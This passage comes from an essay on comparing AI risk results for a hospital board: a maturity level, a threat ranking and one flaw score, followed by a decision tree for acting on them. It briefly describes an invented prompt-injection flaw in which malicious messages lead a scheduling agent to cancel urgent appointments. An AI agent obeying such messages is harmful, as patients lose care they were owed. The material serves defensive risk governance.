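| Maturity level and flaw score | One describes practices across the hospital, the other a single flaw in one agent |
| Maturity level and threat ranking | One describes the hospital's practices, the other compares twelve kinds of threat |
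| Threat ranking and flaw score | One concerns prompt injection in all of the hospital's AI systems, the other one example of it in one system |

The flaw's score of 7.1 doesn't confirm the panel's decision to rank prompt injection first, even though the flaw is a case of prompt injection. A threat lower on the list might include a flaw that scores 9.0. Repeating all three assessments in the same week would remove the difference in dates, but the assessments would still cover different things.

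Researchers could still study whether maturity levels predict flaw scores. They would first have to define both for the same object, for example by recording each hospital's maturity level and the highest flaw score among its AI systems. They could then use projection, which doesn't require a common construct. With data from several hundred hospitals, they might report that the highest score at level 2 hospitals is usually between 5.5 and 9.0. An insurer might find that range useful, but it wouldn't help the scheduling agent's supplier, because it describes hospitals in general and doesn't show whether this agent has a flaw.

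Conversions between results of the same kind are more likely to succeed. Suppose two firms each send 200 malicious messages to the same version of the scheduling agent in the same week, and both count wrongly cancelled appointments. Their results meet the tests for same case and common construct by design. If the firms repeat this with a few hundred agents in hospitals, banks and shops, they can find out whether a 7% from one firm corresponds to a 7% or a 12% from the other, and how much that correspondence varies. Auditors could test a conversion between two maturity models in the same way by applying both to the same organizations.

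Two AI scales need such a study even if both run from 0 to 10, because their numbers have no common definition. Safety integrity levels, by contrast, are defined by numerical failure rates, so engineers can check a claimed level against the rate.

### Deciding without a common scale

The board doesn't need a conversion to make most decisions. It can put the results side by side, with enough detail to prevent misreading, and set a separate requirement for each. The requirements and the facts about testing here are invented:

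| | Maturity level | Threat ranking | Flaw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Level 2 of 3 | Prompt injection first of 12 | 7.1 of 10 |
| Object | The hospital's AI risk management practices | Threats to all its AI systems | One flaw in the scheduling agent |
| Date | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Source | Auditor, from documents and interviews | Panel of specialists | Testing firm, using AIVSS |
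| Requirement | At least level 2 | A tested defense against each of the top three threats | No flaw at 7.0 or above in a running system |
| Met? | Yes | No: nobody has tested the message filter | No |

The table shows that the board needs to test the filter and deal with the flaw. Averaging the three results would have hidden both needs. The maturity level also can't offset the flaw, which is sensible because a good written policy doesn't restore a patient's cancelled appointment.

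The board has to justify each requirement separately. The 7.0 limit is for AIVSS scores and would mean something different for CVSS. A limit also treats a narrow miss like a wide one, so 7.1 and 9.9 both fail. If that matters, the board can use a decision tree, which attaches a different action to each answer. SSVC works in this way for software flaws. A tree for the scheduling agent might have four questions:

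1. Can a known flaw let an outsider cancel an urgent appointment without a human's approval? If so, turn off automatic cancellations today.
2. Does any remaining flaw in the agent score 7.0 or more? If so, repair it within a week.
3. Has the hospital tested its defenses against the top-ranked threat since the agent's last update? If not, test them before giving the agent any new permissions.
4. Is the hospital at level 2 or higher? If not, close the gaps that the auditor found before buying another agent.

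The answer to the first question is yes, so the hospital turns off automatic cancellations and has a receptionist confirm each one. This lowers the flaw's score to 6.3, so the answer to the second question is no. On the third question, the hospital finds it still has to test the message filter. On the fourth, its maturity level of 2 is high enough, so the board can consider buying another agent. The hospital has used all three kinds of result without adding, averaging or converting any of them.

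The order of the questions is a value judgement, because it puts immediate danger to patients ahead of everything else. The board should make that judgement openly, and specialists can then argue about it. They can also test the tree by checking whether it would have led to the right action in past incidents.

Neither method is enough when the board has to choose how to spend money. Suppose it has $30,000 and can either work toward maturity level 3 or buy software that holds urgent cancellations for approval. If both options would meet the minimum requirements, those requirements can't determine the choice. The board would have to estimate how much harm each option prevents, in a common unit such as missed urgent appointments per year. A table that converted maturity levels into flaw scores wouldn't provide that estimate, even if it passed all eight tests.
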